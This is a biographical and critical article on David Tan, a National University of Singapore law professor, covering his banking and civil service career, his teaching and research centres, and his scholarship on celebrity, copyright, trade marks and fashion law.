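# David Tan, professor of intellectual property and technology law at the National University of Singapore

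## Education, government service and posts at the National University of Singapore

David Tan is a Singaporean legal scholar who writes mainly on intellectual property and on how the law treats fame. He is a professor at the National University of Singapore Faculty of Law (NUS Law), where he has taught since December 2008. At the faculty's research centres, he is one of three co-directors of the Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and the Law (TRAIL) and heads the intellectual property work of the EW Barker Centre for Law and Business. Melbourne Law School's *Professor David Tan*, a staff profile covering his 2026 teaching there, lists both posts. TRAIL's news page, *Highlights*, lists him as co-director at a book launch on 8 June 2026 and reports a lecture he gave in London on 29 October 2026.

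The fullest record of Tan's career is his own curriculum vitae (Tan, 2026), whose latest version is dated 1 March 2026. NUS Law's staff page, *David TAN*, lists the same degrees and confirms that he worked in banking, consulting and government. The CV is almost the only source for what he did in those earlier jobs, and it was written to present him well.

### The legal terms

Copyright lets the creator of an original work, such as a novel, a song or a photograph, control who copies it for a limited period. It protects the creator's expression of an idea but leaves others free to use the idea. A trade mark is a sign, usually a name or a logo, that shows which business a product comes from. Its owner can stop other traders from using a sign that would confuse buyers.

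A celebrity's face fits neither category well, since it is not an authored work and is rarely registered as a logo. Personality rights protect a person's name, image, voice and other identifying features, and they vary greatly between countries. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of one's identity. A singer there can sue a shoe company that puts her picture on a billboard without asking, even if no shopper believed she had endorsed the shoes. Singapore, Australia and England have no such general right, and the singer would probably rely on passing off, a common law claim against a trader who misrepresents a connection with someone else's business or reputation. She would have to show that the billboard misled people and harmed the goodwill attached to her name.

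Fair use is a flexible exception in copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The exception matters for generative AI systems, which produce new text, images, sound or video, because developers generally copy large collections of existing works to train them.

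### Melbourne, DBS Bank and Harvard

Tan earned a Bachelor of Laws with first class honours and a Bachelor of Commerce at the University of Melbourne, graduating in 1995. He won the RJ Hamer and Corrs Chambers Westgarth prizes in constitutional and administrative law, the Price Waterhouse prize in contracts and the Rayne Dickson Memorial Exhibition Prize in health and medical law. The earliest publications on his CV are a 1994 article on judicial independence in China and two 1995 articles, one on fiduciaries (people who owe a legal duty of loyalty) and one on Australian company law. His first listed piece on intellectual property, about Stravinsky's *Firebird*, came out in 1996.

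Tan spent the summer of 1994–95 at the Melbourne office of the consultancy McKinsey, which by his account had never before hired an undergraduate as a summer business analyst. He turned down McKinsey's offer of a full-time job and returned to Singapore, where he joined the Development Bank of Singapore (DBS) in January 1996.

He stayed with DBS until November 2001. He first worked on project finance deals in international banking, then moved to corporate communications and an internal change programme that the bank ran with McKinsey. He held workshops for senior managers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Thailand, launched a staff magazine and advised the chief executive on internal communications. He also managed the bank's strategy for donations and sponsorship, and started an annual festival of drama, dance and music under its name. Tan adds in an earlier CV, from 2020, that he led the negotiations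 for the endowment that set up the DBS Arts Centre, home of the Singapore Repertory Theatre, in 2001.

Tan received a Master of Laws from Harvard in 1999 on a Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship. His CV lists unbroken employment at DBS from 1996 to 2001 and no study leave, so it is unclear how he combined the job with the degree.

### Two government directorships

In December 2001 Tan joined the Singapore Administrative Service, the corps from which the government draws its senior civil servants. His first post was director of the International Talent Division at the Ministry of Manpower. The division worked to bring skilled foreigners to Singapore and keep in touch with Singaporeans abroad. It did this through Contact Singapore, a network of offices in nine cities: Boston, Chicago, San Francisco, London, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Chennai, Sydney and Singapore. Tan puts the staff at over 70 in one part of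 his CV and over 80 in another.

Tan's division helped employers recruit abroad and reviewed how rival countries competed for the same people, but much of its work was marketing Singapore as a place to live. He devised a print campaign of testimonials, "Singapore. Your World of Possibilities", which ran in parts of the United States, Europe and China.

In September 2004 he moved to the Ministry of Community Development, Youth and Sports as director of its Sports Division, and he stayed until February 2006. The largest project there was the Sports Hub, a S$1.3 billion complex with a 55,000-seat stadium, an indoor arena and an aquatic centre. The government wanted private partners to help deliver it, and Tan oversaw the launch of the tender, with a roadshow to potential bidders in New York, London, Hong Kong and Sydney. He was also responsible for developing the country's Sports School and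 Sports Institute, and he co-wrote the lyrics of a sports anthem for the national team.

The selected publications in his CV show a gap in his legal writing during these years, with a long article on outer space in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 2000 and no other legal article until 2008. When he returned to scholarship, he was in his late thirties and had spent about ten years in banking and government, much of that time working on publicity.

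### Doctoral study in Melbourne

Tan left the civil service in February 2006 for Trinity College, a residential college of the University of Melbourne where he had lived as an undergraduate. He ran the tutorial programme for Bachelor of Commerce students as Director of Commerce Studies, and taught tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and constitutional law as Resident Tutor in Law. He enrolled for a PhD at Melbourne Law School the same year. According to the school, he also taught constitutional law there in 2007.

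NUS Law appointed Tan to an academic post in December 2008, before he received his PhD in 2010.

### Posts at NUS Law

Tan has held academic ranks, faculty offices and centre posts at the same time, so his appointments overlap.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | Assistant Professor |
| 1 July 2012 | Associate Professor, with tenure |
| 2013 to 2019 | Director (Communications) |
| January 2015 to June 2021 | Vice Dean (Academic Affairs) |
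| July 2016 to July 2018 | Dean's Chair |
| 1 July 2018 | Professor |
| 2019 onward in his CV; in post by July 2018 according to NUS Law | Head (earlier Director) of Intellectual Property, EW Barker Centre |
| 2019 to 2022 | Deputy Director, TRAIL |
| 2022 onward | Co-Director, TRAIL |

Tan received tenure three and a half years after he arrived. In his communications post, he drew on his work at DBS to remake the alumni magazine and the law degree brochures, and to set the marketing strategy for the taught programmes.

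The vice deanship was Tan's heaviest administrative job. For six and a half years he oversaw the curriculum of every undergraduate and postgraduate taught degree in the faculty, and chaired the committees on curriculum and on teaching excellence. NUS Law's *David Tan promoted to full Professor* (2018) also credits him with bringing in leading visiting professors and with a vital part in the Sheridan Fellows programme, which recruits and develops young Singapore law scholars.

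Tan held the title of Dean's Chair as an associate professor, until the month of his promotion. Melbourne Law School describes him as the first person to hold it at NUS. His CVs list no separate duties for it.

The sources disagree only on when his EW Barker post began. Both of his CVs date the headship from 2019, but the promotion notice of 1 July 2018 already calls him the centre's Director of Intellectual Property. By then, according to NUS Law, he had launched a lecture series for distinguished visitors and an annual seminar series with the IP Academy, a training body, in that role. A change of title from director to head in 2019 would explain the difference, but neither the notice nor the CVs record one. His employer issued the notice at the time, so it is better evidence that he was doing the work by mid-2018. The post involves arranging the centre's intellectual property events for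 practising lawyers and representing the centre at them. A seminar programme from IPOS International (2023), the training arm of Singapore's intellectual property office, lists him as giving an opening address in February 2023 as Head (Intellectual Property).

TRAIL, the newer of the two centres, began in December 2019 with Daniel Seng, another NUS law academic, as its founding director, according to TRAIL's *Year in Review 2025* (2026). An early brochure, TRAIL (2020), shows Tan as one of Seng's two deputies, alongside Chang Ee-Chien from the university's School of Computing. As deputy, Tan organised the conference that launched the centre and edited the resulting journal issue.

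His CV lists him as co-director from 2022 but doesn't give a month. CUHK Law's *Prof. David TAN* (2023), a speaker's biography for a Hong Kong conference in March 2023, also uses the new title. Seng remained in the leadership until 2025. Andrew Simester, the dean of NUS Law, reports in *Letter from the Dean* (2026) that Tan Cheng Han and Ernest Lim succeeded Seng in July 2025, joining David Tan as co-directors. The three now sign the centre's annual report together and jointly run its conferences and publications.

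### Honours and outside appointments

Trinity College gave Tan an Oakleaf Award in 2022. According to the college's *Alumni Awards*, it created the awards for its 150th anniversary to recognise living alumni and supporters who had made a notable contribution to the college or the wider community. A committee of 13 set out to choose 150 people. Tan's citation in the college's *Oakleaf Awards* is "for services to the arts, law and education". Trinity had already named its visual arts studio after him, and Tan says in *Spotlight on David Tan* that he donated towards the space.

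In 2024 Tan became a Professorial Fellow of the academy that serves the Attorney-General's Chambers (the Singapore government's lawyers) and the Legal Service. Of his appointments since leaving the civil service, this is the closest to the state's legal work, although his CV gives only the title and the year.

His other outside posts are mostly advisory. He has been a Senior Fellow of Melbourne's law faculty since 2014. Since 2015 he has advised the publications committee of the Law Society of Singapore and served as a contributing editor of the Australian journal *Media & Arts Law Review*. He also joined the advisory boards of *Persona Studies* and of a Max Planck encyclopedia of comparative constitutional law that year. He was a consultant to Singapore's National Arts Council in 2022 and 2023. He became a vice president of the Singapore Badminton Association in September 2024 and joined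 the advisory board of the National Museum of Singapore in January 2025.

The museum post reflects Tan's interest in art and fashion, which is close to his legal subjects. He is a fine art and fashion photographer who has held solo exhibitions with Cartier and Versace, and he has collected more than 200 designer jackets and donated one to Singapore's national collection, according to Roots' *Versace black trench coat*.

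## Teaching, curriculum work and the two research centres

Tan taught his first entertainment law class in 2009, within about a year of joining NUS Law. *My students left my classroom. They didn't leave my life* (Tan, 2026), an essay for the *Straits Times*, is about staying in touch with former students over coffee or fried chicken. In it, he remembers a student from the 2009 class who sat near the back and chatted and laughed with him, while many of her classmates were more reverential.

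### The courses he started

Tan introduced four courses at the faculty: Entertainment Law, Freedom of Speech, Privacy and Data Protection Law, and Fashion Law. Fashion Law is probably the newest, since Tan (2020) names only the other three in his CV of July that year.

He still teaches two of the four courses. His NUS Law staff profile lists his current courses as Entertainment Law, Fashion Law and two versions of Law of Torts, one of them for the Juris Doctor (JD), a graduate-entry law degree.

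Entertainment Law begins with what famous people, brands and fictional characters mean to the public, then covers the lawsuits that celebrities and rights owners bring over them. NUS Law's 2025–26 course list, *Graduate Certificate in Intellectual Property & Technology Law*, gives examples including Elvis Presley, Michael Jordan, Andy Warhol and *Star Wars*. Students learn copyright, trade mark and right of publicity law mainly through cases from California, New York and the United Kingdom. The faculty says this is "not a course on entertainment law in Singapore", though the principles may be relevant there. The foreign focus suits the subject because Singapore has no right of publicity and Hollywood is in California. A six-hour take-home exam counts for 80% of the mark, and the top student wins the S$1,000 MediaCorp Prize.

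Fashion Law is more advanced, and students must first have taken Entertainment Law or a general course in intellectual property. They read fashion theory and cultural studies before any legal doctrine, to understand why people dress as they do and how clothes communicate. This matters legally because a constitutional right to free expression may protect a way of dressing that expresses something. The course then covers copyright, trade marks, designs and geographical indications, which reserve names such as Champagne for products from a particular place. The cases include copyright suits against Balenciaga and Guess, trade mark registrations by Off-White and Hermès, and claims by Rolex, Christian Louboutin and Tiffany. Students also look at trends such as "counterfeit chic", in which fashion brands play with the look of fakes.

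Benjamin Wong, a lecturer at the faculty, now teaches the privacy course. Most of it covers Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012, with comparisons to the rules in the European Union and China. It trains students to advise organisations on local law, which is not an aim of Tan's two courses. Practising lawyers can take all three courses and earn up to 36 continuing professional education points for each.

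Aakanksha Kumar of Jindal Global Law School in India loosely adapted a course on celebrity, with permission, from Tan's spring 2012 curriculum for the course then titled "Entertainment Law: Popular Iconography and the Celebrity". Kumar describes the Indian version as heavily modified and taught an earlier form of it in 2019 at NALSAR, another Indian law school.

Tan has also taught overseas. According to Melbourne Law School, he has regularly offered Intellectual Property and Popular Culture there since 2014, as an intensive course for JD students. He taught Entertainment Law at the University of Hong Kong and tort law at the University of Tokyo. He has been a visiting teacher at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at King's College London, where he taught at the Center for Transnational Legal Studies, which runs a programme for students from around the world.

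### Teaching awards and changes to the degrees

Tan had won the faculty's teaching excellence award twice by July 2018, when NUS Law announced his promotion to full professor. The announcement doesn't include the years of the awards. The faculty also credits him with increasing the number and quality of seminars on teaching, particularly on assessment and the use of technology in class. It gives no figures, and a promotion notice is bound to be favourable.

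Tan (2026) writes in his CV that as vice dean he led the design and launch of a new JD programme, the largest curriculum change he claims in that role. He now teaches torts to its students. He also led a review of how the faculty awards classes of honours, the grades such as "first class" that appear on a graduate's Bachelor of Laws degree. The review had at least begun by July 2018, but neither the CV nor the promotion notice gives its outcome.

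Tan started two webinar series. The Law and Technology Primer was for all undergraduates, and "Being A Woman In Law", which he ran with the student law club, was for female undergraduates.

The primer dealt with a problem that Daniel Seng of TRAIL later described to New Zealand's chief justice, in July 2024. Seng said that NUS had been teaching the law of technology, but that students without a technical background could not fully grasp the legal issues (TRAIL, *Year in Review 2024*, 2024).

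In May 2022 the *Straits Times* reported that the faculty's first-year law students would take two new compulsory modules, one on law and technology and one on data literacy, according to TSMP Law Corporation's *Adrian Tan quoted in ST* (2022). David Tan had left the vice deanship almost a year earlier, so it is unclear how much he contributed to this change.

Tan also spoke about legal education at a law conference in Kuala Lumpur in August 2018 and to a forum of law deans in Florida in February 2020. In July 2020 he published an article on the subject, "Transnationalism, Technology and Tradition: What We Are (And Should Be) Teaching", in the *Singapore Law Gazette*. The first two themes in the title match his work as vice dean, when he was recruiting foreign visiting professors and introducing undergraduates to technology.

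### The EW Barker Centre and the yearly seminars

The EW Barker Centre funds research on law and business and holds events for the legal profession. Both research grants on Tan's CV came from the centre. A grant of $74,229 supported an edited book on fashion and intellectual property. Another of $75,915 supports a project with Graeme Austin, a law professor in Wellington and Melbourne, on cheaper and fairer ways to settle disputes in the creative industries.

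Each January and February, the centre and IPOS International run four seminars called Developments in IP Law. They update lawyers on the past year's court decisions and policy changes in copyright, patents, trade marks with passing off, and confidential information with privacy. Academics and officials give short talks, and a judge often joins them to take questions. According to TRAIL, 150 or more legal professionals attend each session.

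Tan's seminars for practising lawyers use the comparative method of his courses. He usually explains American cases, and he also summarises Singapore's copyright decisions. In January 2024 he discussed the US Supreme Court's fair use ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation. At the trade mark session a week later, he covered the same court's decision on Bad Spaniels, a dog toy that parodies a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. His 2025 trade mark talk included a dispute over traders who refit and resell old Rolex watches.

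Tan says in his CV that he "initiated" the co-branded series as head of intellectual property at the centre. But the 2025 series was the 12th, so if it has run every year, it began in 2014, at least several years before the centre appointed him. His annual series with the IP Academy, now part of IPOS International, had started by July 2018. He may have brought the centre into an existing series, or the numbering may include earlier seminars under another name.

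### TRAIL's seminars, conferences and talk show

TRAIL studies how the law should deal with new technology. Its academics run seminars, publish research and brief visiting judges, ministers and business delegations. In 2024 their projects included an analysis of the notices that copyright owners send to have material removed from the internet, and a study, with computer scientists, of what eye tracking in virtual reality headsets could reveal.

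The launch conference that Tan organised in December 2019 was about privacy rather than AI. TRAIL held it with the Asian Privacy Scholars Network, and the papers appeared in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* in 2021. The pandemic began soon after the conference, and Seng started TRAIL's regular seminar series on Zoom.

Later conferences covered several of Tan's interests. In November 2022 TRAIL hosted the annual conference of the Asian Pacific Copyright Association. In August 2024 Tan convened a two-day meeting on air and space law with the EW Barker Centre and McGill University. One panel revisited his 2000 article on outer space. The speakers found that international regulation had progressed only modestly since then, despite decades of scholarship calling for better oversight.

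That same month, he chaired a seminar on copyright and generative AI with the Singapore Academy of Law, which serves the country's legal profession. He recruited three senior lawyers from private practice and the chief legal counsel of the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) to speak to more than 60 people. He has also appeared at TRAIL's careers talks, where lawyers tell students about work in intellectual property, technology and media. More than 50 students attended the talk he moderated in October 2025.

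TRAIL launched a talk show, TechTalk@TRAIL, on 16 April 2026 to reach a wider audience. Tan hosts the show and is its executive producer. NUS's *TechTalk@TRAIL in conversation with Min-Liang Tan* describes it as a "bi-annual" series in which a technology leader gives an opening address and then talks with one or two prominent lawyers.

The first guest was Min-Liang Tan, an NUS law graduate who co-founded the gaming company Razer. He spoke with Tan Cheng Han, president of the Law Society of Singapore and a co-director of TRAIL. NUS Law's *Min-Liang Tan fronts inaugural TechTalk@TRAIL* (2026) reports that they discussed Razer's use of generative AI and whether AI is displacing junior lawyers. TRAIL's news page, which TRAIL updated in late October or later, lists no second episode.

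### The conference of August 2025

On 4 and 5 August 2025, TRAIL and the EW Barker Centre brought more than 100 people from over a dozen countries to the conference "Intellectual Property and Technology in the 21st Century". The law schools of Columbia, Oxford and Tsinghua co-hosted it. TRAIL calls the conference the first academic collaboration of its kind among the four institutions.

Google, the TikTok owner ByteDance and the law firm Baker McKenzie were the presenting sponsors. IPOS, the Singapore Academy of Law and the local branch of AIPPI, an international intellectual property association, were institutional partners. Google and ByteDance had a direct interest in the agenda, since both develop generative AI and one topic was whether companies may lawfully train language models on copyrighted works. TRAIL's account does not cover how much the sponsors paid or whether they influenced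 the programme.

Daren Tang, head of the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, gave the keynote. He called generative AI "a skilful replicator" that lacks real originality, and urged lawmakers to keep human creators at the centre of the system.

More than thirty presentations followed. He Tianxiang of City University of Hong Kong argued that anyone claiming copyright in AI-generated material should have to prove human authorship, rather than the public having to disprove it. Shyamkrishna Balganesh of Columbia discussed who is responsible for harmful output, such as whether to blame the user, the system or someone else when a user's prompt leads a chatbot to produce a defamatory falsehood. Balganesh called this the problem of "artificial causation" and argued that it affects many areas of law that assume a human actor.

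Tan moderated a roundtable with Tang and the chief executives of the Singaporean and British intellectual property offices, Tan Kong Hwee and Adam Williams. He also gave a paper on technology and fashion's "negative space", an area where creative work thrives with little intellectual property protection. He held senior posts at both of the NUS centres that organised the event, but TRAIL does not name a convenor, so it is uncertain how much of the organising he did.

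On 6 August, Tan and Austin convened a symposium for their project on disputes in the creative industries. Academics met representatives of IPOS, the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, a Singaporean association of composers and authors, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's mediation centre. The speakers discussed how mediation, arbitration and other schemes could help creators who cannot afford a long court case. The organisers plan to turn the papers into a book.

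### The conference of December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, TRAIL's next large conference, on AI governance and liability, was scheduled for 10 and 11 December, according to NUS Law's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence*. Columbia, Oxford and Tsinghua are again among the organisers, and the universities of Pennsylvania and Toronto and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile have joined them.

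The subject is broader than in 2025. TRAIL's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 27 papers, of which only a few are about copyright. Others cover the right to a human decision, liability for AI agents, the use of AI in courts and the effects of AI on animals. Tan's co-director Ernest Lim is among the authors, but Tan is not.

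## Writing on celebrity, copyright, trade marks and free speech

In much of his research, as in his courses on entertainment and fashion, Tan first asks what a celebrity, a handbag or a copied picture means to an audience, and then which uses of that meaning the law should control. He draws on semiotics, the study of how signs such as a logo or a famous face carry meaning, and on cultural studies, which examines how people make and use popular culture.

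Legal scholars had used cultural studies before Tan, mostly to attack intellectual property. Michael Madow and Rosemary Coombe criticised the right of publicity for privatising images that belong to everyone's culture. In *The Commercial Appropriation of Fame* (2017), Tan takes an approach he calls "pragmatic", keeping the existing legal claims and using cultural research to decide how far they should reach. He combines several schools of theory, including Richard Dyer's work on Hollywood stars and Stuart Hall's on how audiences interpret media. The mixture suits a practical project, but it also lets Tan pick whichever theory supports the rule he prefers.

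### The argument of the 2017 book

Tan worked out much of the argument in articles he published from 2008 onwards. Four articles from 2010 and 2011 cover the same subjects as the book's central chapters: how audiences recognise a celebrity, what an advertiser takes from a celebrity, political speech and passing off.

Tan begins with the idea that a star's public image is the joint product of what he calls the "celebrity trinity": the famous person, the audience, and producers such as the media, advertising agencies and publicists. He criticises American courts for usually considering only the famous person. He also adopts the historian Daniel Boorstin's definition of a celebrity as someone "known for his well-knownness", which makes talent and achievement irrelevant. A celebrity's commercial value comes from many people recognising them and attaching similar meanings to them.

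Tan argues that a celebrity should be able to sue over the use of anything that clearly brings them to mind, not only their name or face, because recognition is what matters. An American appeals court took this view when it let the game show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blond wig on a *Wheel of Fortune* set. In 1974, the same court had let a racing driver sue over a cigarette advertisement that showed his distinctive car.

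That would be a very broad right, so Tan narrows it at the next stage. Courts often presume that an advertiser who uses a recognisable celebrity has taken something of value. Tan would require the celebrity to show that the advertiser took "associative value", the appeal that passes from a star to a product. He relies on the consumer researcher Grant McCracken, who described this process in 1989. For example, when a watchmaker advertises its watch with a tennis champion whom the public sees as disciplined and elegant, some of those qualities seem to attach to the watch. Shoppers then buy it partly to feel disciplined and elegant themselves. Tan would impose liability only where there is a "direct and substantial" connection between the benefit the advertiser wanted and this appeal.

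Tan also wants the law to protect more political speech. People use celebrities to argue about race, gender and national identity, and he thinks the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, should protect some of these uses.

The narrowing is the most useful part of the argument and the hardest to apply. A judge would have to distinguish an advertisement that borrows a star's qualities from one that only attracts attention. Marketing firms measure how familiar and likeable celebrities are, but those scores can't show whether a particular advertisement transferred any of that appeal to a product.

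### An athlete in an advertisement

Suppose a drinks company advertises its new sports drink with a photograph of an Olympic swimmer, without asking her. The advertisement doesn't say that she drinks or recommends it.

In Singapore, England or Australia she would probably sue for passing off, and she would have to prove goodwill, misrepresentation and damage. A well-known athlete should find goodwill easy to prove, since courts accept press coverage and audience figures as evidence, but it could be harder if she had never endorsed anything. In a 2015 case about a Hong Kong television service, the UK Supreme Court held that a business needs actual customers in the country where it sues. Tan (2017), in *Image Rights and Data Protection*, argues that courts should not require this of celebrities, because their goodwill lies in their commercial potential. He concedes that every celebrity who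 had sued over an unauthorised endorsement by then had a history of sponsorships.

The main dispute would be over misrepresentation, because the advertisement makes no explicit claim. Tan (2010), in *The Fame Monster Reloaded*, defends courts that look at the overall impression. In one example, the Australian telephone company Telecom ran an advertisement showing the swimmer Kieren Perkins in a cap with its logo. An appeal court found that this misrepresented him as sponsored by the company and as having agreed to the use. Tan thinks such rulings match how advertising now works, since luxury and sports brands often show a star next to a product without stating an endorsement. But he warns courts against treating every recognisable face as an endorsement, which would make the misrepresentation requirement meaningless.

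Damage could be the fee that the company should have paid. Talksport, a British radio station, altered a photograph so that the racing driver Eddie Irvine seemed to be holding a radio with the station's name on it. The trial judge awarded him £2,000, which the Court of Appeal raised to £25,000, the amount it considered a reasonable endorsement fee. The legal scholar Hazel Carty objects that free riding on someone's fame is not in itself damage. Tan replies that once a celebrity has proved goodwill and misrepresentation, a court has no good reason to refuse a remedy, and that a lack of earlier endorsements should only reduce the award.

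In a US state with a right of publicity, the swimmer would not need to argue about what shoppers believed. If the company added a large caption saying that she had never tried the drink, a right of publicity claim would probably survive, but a passing off claim would probably fail. The singer Olivia Newton-John lost an Australian case over a cosmetics advertisement that showed a lookalike with the words "Olivia? No, Maybelline", because even a casual reader would see that she had no connection with the product.

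The outcome under Tan's narrower version of the right is less clear. Tan wrote in 2010 that if consumers don't believe in a connection, no associative value has passed to the product. If so, the captioned advertisement would be lawful under both claims, and a right of publicity limited to associative value would add little to passing off. McCracken's model doesn't settle the point, because it describes endorsements that celebrities have agreed to give. Quite possibly, a glamorous photograph makes a drink more attractive even to people who have read the disclaimer.

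Passing off can also protect an athlete more than American law does. The artist Rick Rush sold prints showing Tiger Woods at the Masters golf tournament, and Woods's licensing company sued. It lost in a US appeals court, which gave artistic expression more weight than survey evidence that some people thought Woods was connected with the prints. Tan believes Woods would have had a better chance in Australia, where passing off has no separate free speech defence. This is a drawback for artists, which Tan addresses only in part by suggesting that judges could consider political uses of a celebrity's image when deciding whether anyone was misled.

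### Why data protection law doesn't fill the gap

A photograph of an identifiable person counts as personal data under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012, so the swimmer might hope to use that law instead. Tan argues that the Act was poorly suited to such cases, at least as it stood in 2017. Parliament designed it to govern how organisations collect and handle information, not how they use someone's fame to sell goods. Tan thinks an advertiser might well breach the Act by using a celebrity's photograph. But he doubts a court would award the celebrity the advertiser's profits or compensation for lost endorsement income, because the right to sue under the Act seemed to him to concern privacy.

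The Act also let organisations use "publicly available" data without consent, including anything that could be observed about a person in a public place. Tan uses the actress Katherine Heigl's case to illustrate the problem. In March 2014 the New York pharmacy chain Duane Reade tweeted a paparazzi photograph of her leaving one of its shops and wrote that she couldn't resist shopping there. Heigl sued for US$6 million under New York law, and the chain settled that August by agreeing to donate to her animal welfare foundation. Tan concludes that the Act would have given her no remedy in Singapore because she was on a public street.

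Tan predicted that a local celebrity would have a high chance of succeeding in a passing off claim, but he had found few celebrity passing off cases in Singapore. The two claimants he discusses in his 2010 article, a politician and a model, both sued for defamation. The politician, Chiam See Tong, won $50,000 from a restaurant that had advertised itself with a picture of him singing karaoke at a charity event. The court compensated him for the harm to his reputation and feelings, so the award is little evidence of the market value of his image.

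### What reviewers made of the book

Peter Jaszi (2017), an American copyright scholar, reviewed *The Commercial Appropriation of Fame* for the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, which NUS Law publishes. He called it "the one indispensable volume on the right of publicity" and particularly liked its attempt to set limits on that right. He thought courts and legislatures had created the right for practical reasons and left its exceptions vague. In his view, Tan offered a principle that could make sense of those exceptions.

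Jaszi also raised two objections, which he called "mere quibbles" but which are more serious than that. One concerns ownership. If the audience helps to create a celebrity's image, it's odd to give the celebrity the exclusive right to it. American copyright law lets each co-author of a work use it, and Jaszi asks why fans shouldn't have a similar freedom. Tan replies in the book that participatory culture is more an aspiration than a reality, but Jaszi considers this only a partial answer.

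The other objection is about people who aren't famous. Facebook once turned its users' "Likes" into advertisements shown to their friends, and the users sued. A Californian court let the case proceed and called the plaintiffs "celebrities – to their friends". Tan approves of that reasoning, but Jaszi worries that if everyone has associative value, the concept can no longer limit anything. Tan's own writing is unclear on whether the right of publicity requires fame. He states in the book's introduction that it "requires a proof of fame", but in *Image Rights and Data Protection* he notes that anyone can claim it.

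He is also inconsistent about why the right should exist. According to Jaszi, Tan rejects the unjust enrichment argument in the book, the idea that nobody should profit unfairly from another person's identity. In the data protection paper, from the same year, he calls this the most compelling justification.

Other responses were favourable but shorter. Phillip Johnson, quoted on Cambridge University Press's page for the book, called it "a useful and interesting addition" for scholars of personality rights in the *European Intellectual Property Review*. A 2018 review in *Media and Arts Law Review*, where Tan is a contributing editor, described it as engaging. The publisher also prints praise from six well-known academics. Two, Megan Richardson and J. Thomas McCarthy, had already written with Tan, so their comments are weaker evidence than the reviews.

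### Copying that changes a work's meaning

Tan applies similar ideas to copyright. His subjects include Harry Potter fan fiction, superheroes, Disney characters and the artist Richard Prince, who reuses other people's photographs. Much of this work concerns transformative use, the idea that copying is easier to excuse when it gives a work a new purpose or meaning.

The judge Pierre Leval proposed the idea in a 1990 article, and the US Supreme Court adopted it four years later in a case about 2 Live Crew's rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". As Lunney (2025) explains, the court asked whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds new expression, meaning or message.

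In *The Lost Language of the First Amendment in Copyright Fair Use*, Tan (2016) argues that free speech shaped the doctrine of transformative use throughout its first 25 years. Judges rarely need to strike down a copyright law for restricting speech, because fair use already lets them excuse some copying. Tan calls the First Amendment the "invisible hand" behind their decisions. He examines how the doctrine accommodates particular kinds of protected speech and different theories of why speech deserves protection. Because judges and lawyers still find transformative use frustrating to assess, he recommends that they borrow from semiotics, the study of signs and their meanings.

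Semiotics could help a judge decide a dispute over a painting of Mickey Mouse as a soldier. A conventional copyright lawyer might compare the ears, gloves and outlines with Disney's drawings. In Tan's view, the real dispute is over what Mickey stands for. Disney has spent decades making him a sign of innocent fun, and the painter wants him to stand for American military power. A judge who sees this has a reason to treat the painting as speech, even if the painter copied the figure closely. But viewers may disagree about what a picture means, and the judge can't use semiotics to decide whose reading should count.

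The Supreme Court has since made a change of meaning less decisive. In 2023 it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed to a magazine Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. According to Lunney's summary of the court's reasoning, this use was not transformative because both artists wanted their pictures on magazine covers and wanted to be paid for them. The painter of Mickey could still have a good defence for showing the work in a gallery, but a weaker one for licensing it to a company that would otherwise have paid Disney.

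Internet memes may be safer, because most people who post them aren't competing with a photographer to sell licences. In *Copyright Fair Use and the Digital Carnivalesque*, Tan and Wilson (2021) examine how far fair use should protect memes. They expect people to increasingly use existing images to build their public identities online, and conclude that copyright law has been slow to adapt to this "new cultural vocabulary".

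### Brands and fashion

Tan's trade mark work is largely about the difference between a trade mark, which identifies a handbag's maker, and a brand, which can also suggest wealth, taste or rebellion. He used the distinction in the title of a 2010 comment on *City Chain v Louis Vuitton Malletier*, in which Singapore's Court of Appeal had ruled for a watch retailer whose watches carried a flower pattern similar to one of Louis Vuitton's marks. In a longer 2013 article on Louis Vuitton, he used Stuart Hall's terms to describe how a company "encodes" meanings into its products and the public "decodes" them, not always as the company intended. His later work covers brands that play with their own logos and with the look of fakes.

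*Fashion and Intellectual Property*, which Tan edited with Jeanne Fromer of New York University and Dev Gangjee of Oxford, came out in September 2025. It has eleven chapters and is free to read online. In the opening chapter, Tan treats clothes as signs that people use to express their individuality. He connects this idea to upcycling, the remaking of old clothes into new ones, and to fashion that is partly physical and partly digital.

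In the next chapter, Barton Beebe takes a less generous view of fashion, arguing that luxury depends on artificial scarcity and that intellectual property law helps to maintain it. If he is right, a court that protects a luxury brand's meaning also protects its customers' social status, which is harder to justify than preventing confusion.

Their disagreement matters for upcycling, where a designer who cuts up old branded handbags to make a jacket may face a trade mark claim, even though the bags were genuine and the jacket is new. Martin Senftleben argues in the book that courts should treat the reused logos as a valuable form of artistic expression. His view is close to Tan's on transformative copying, but he adds that reuse reduces waste.

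In another chapter, Vicki Huang finds that Australian designers increasingly register shoe shapes as trade marks instead of relying on design rights. Susanna Leong and Irene Calboli would make it harder to register colours and shapes. They prefer a test of whether shoppers rely on the feature to identify the maker, since shoppers may associate a colour with a brand without relying on it.

He Tianxiang, who spoke at TRAIL's 2025 conference, reviewed *Fashion and Intellectual Property* (2026) in NUS Law's own journal. He praised the book's range and coherence and found no fault with it.

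### Free speech, torts and outer space

Tan's work on free speech in Singapore mostly concerns defamation of politicians and contempt of court. In 2011 he wrote about whether Singapore could use the *Reynolds* privilege, an English defence for responsible reporting on matters of public interest. The title of his 2022 article "A Living Tree Cannot Thrive Within Four Walls" refers to the "four walls" approach, under which Singapore's courts interpret the constitution mainly through its own text and give less weight to foreign cases.

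In tort law, Tan has written about when one person owes another a duty of care and when an employer must pay for an employee's wrongdoing. On employers' liability, he favours an "enterprise risk" approach, which looks at the risks a business creates. His book with Joshua Phang, *Economic Torts in Singapore*, is about wrongs that harm a person's business interests. Tan's CV of March 2026 lists it as forthcoming that year. He and Phang published an article in 2022 on one of these wrongs, the tort of causing loss by unlawful means.

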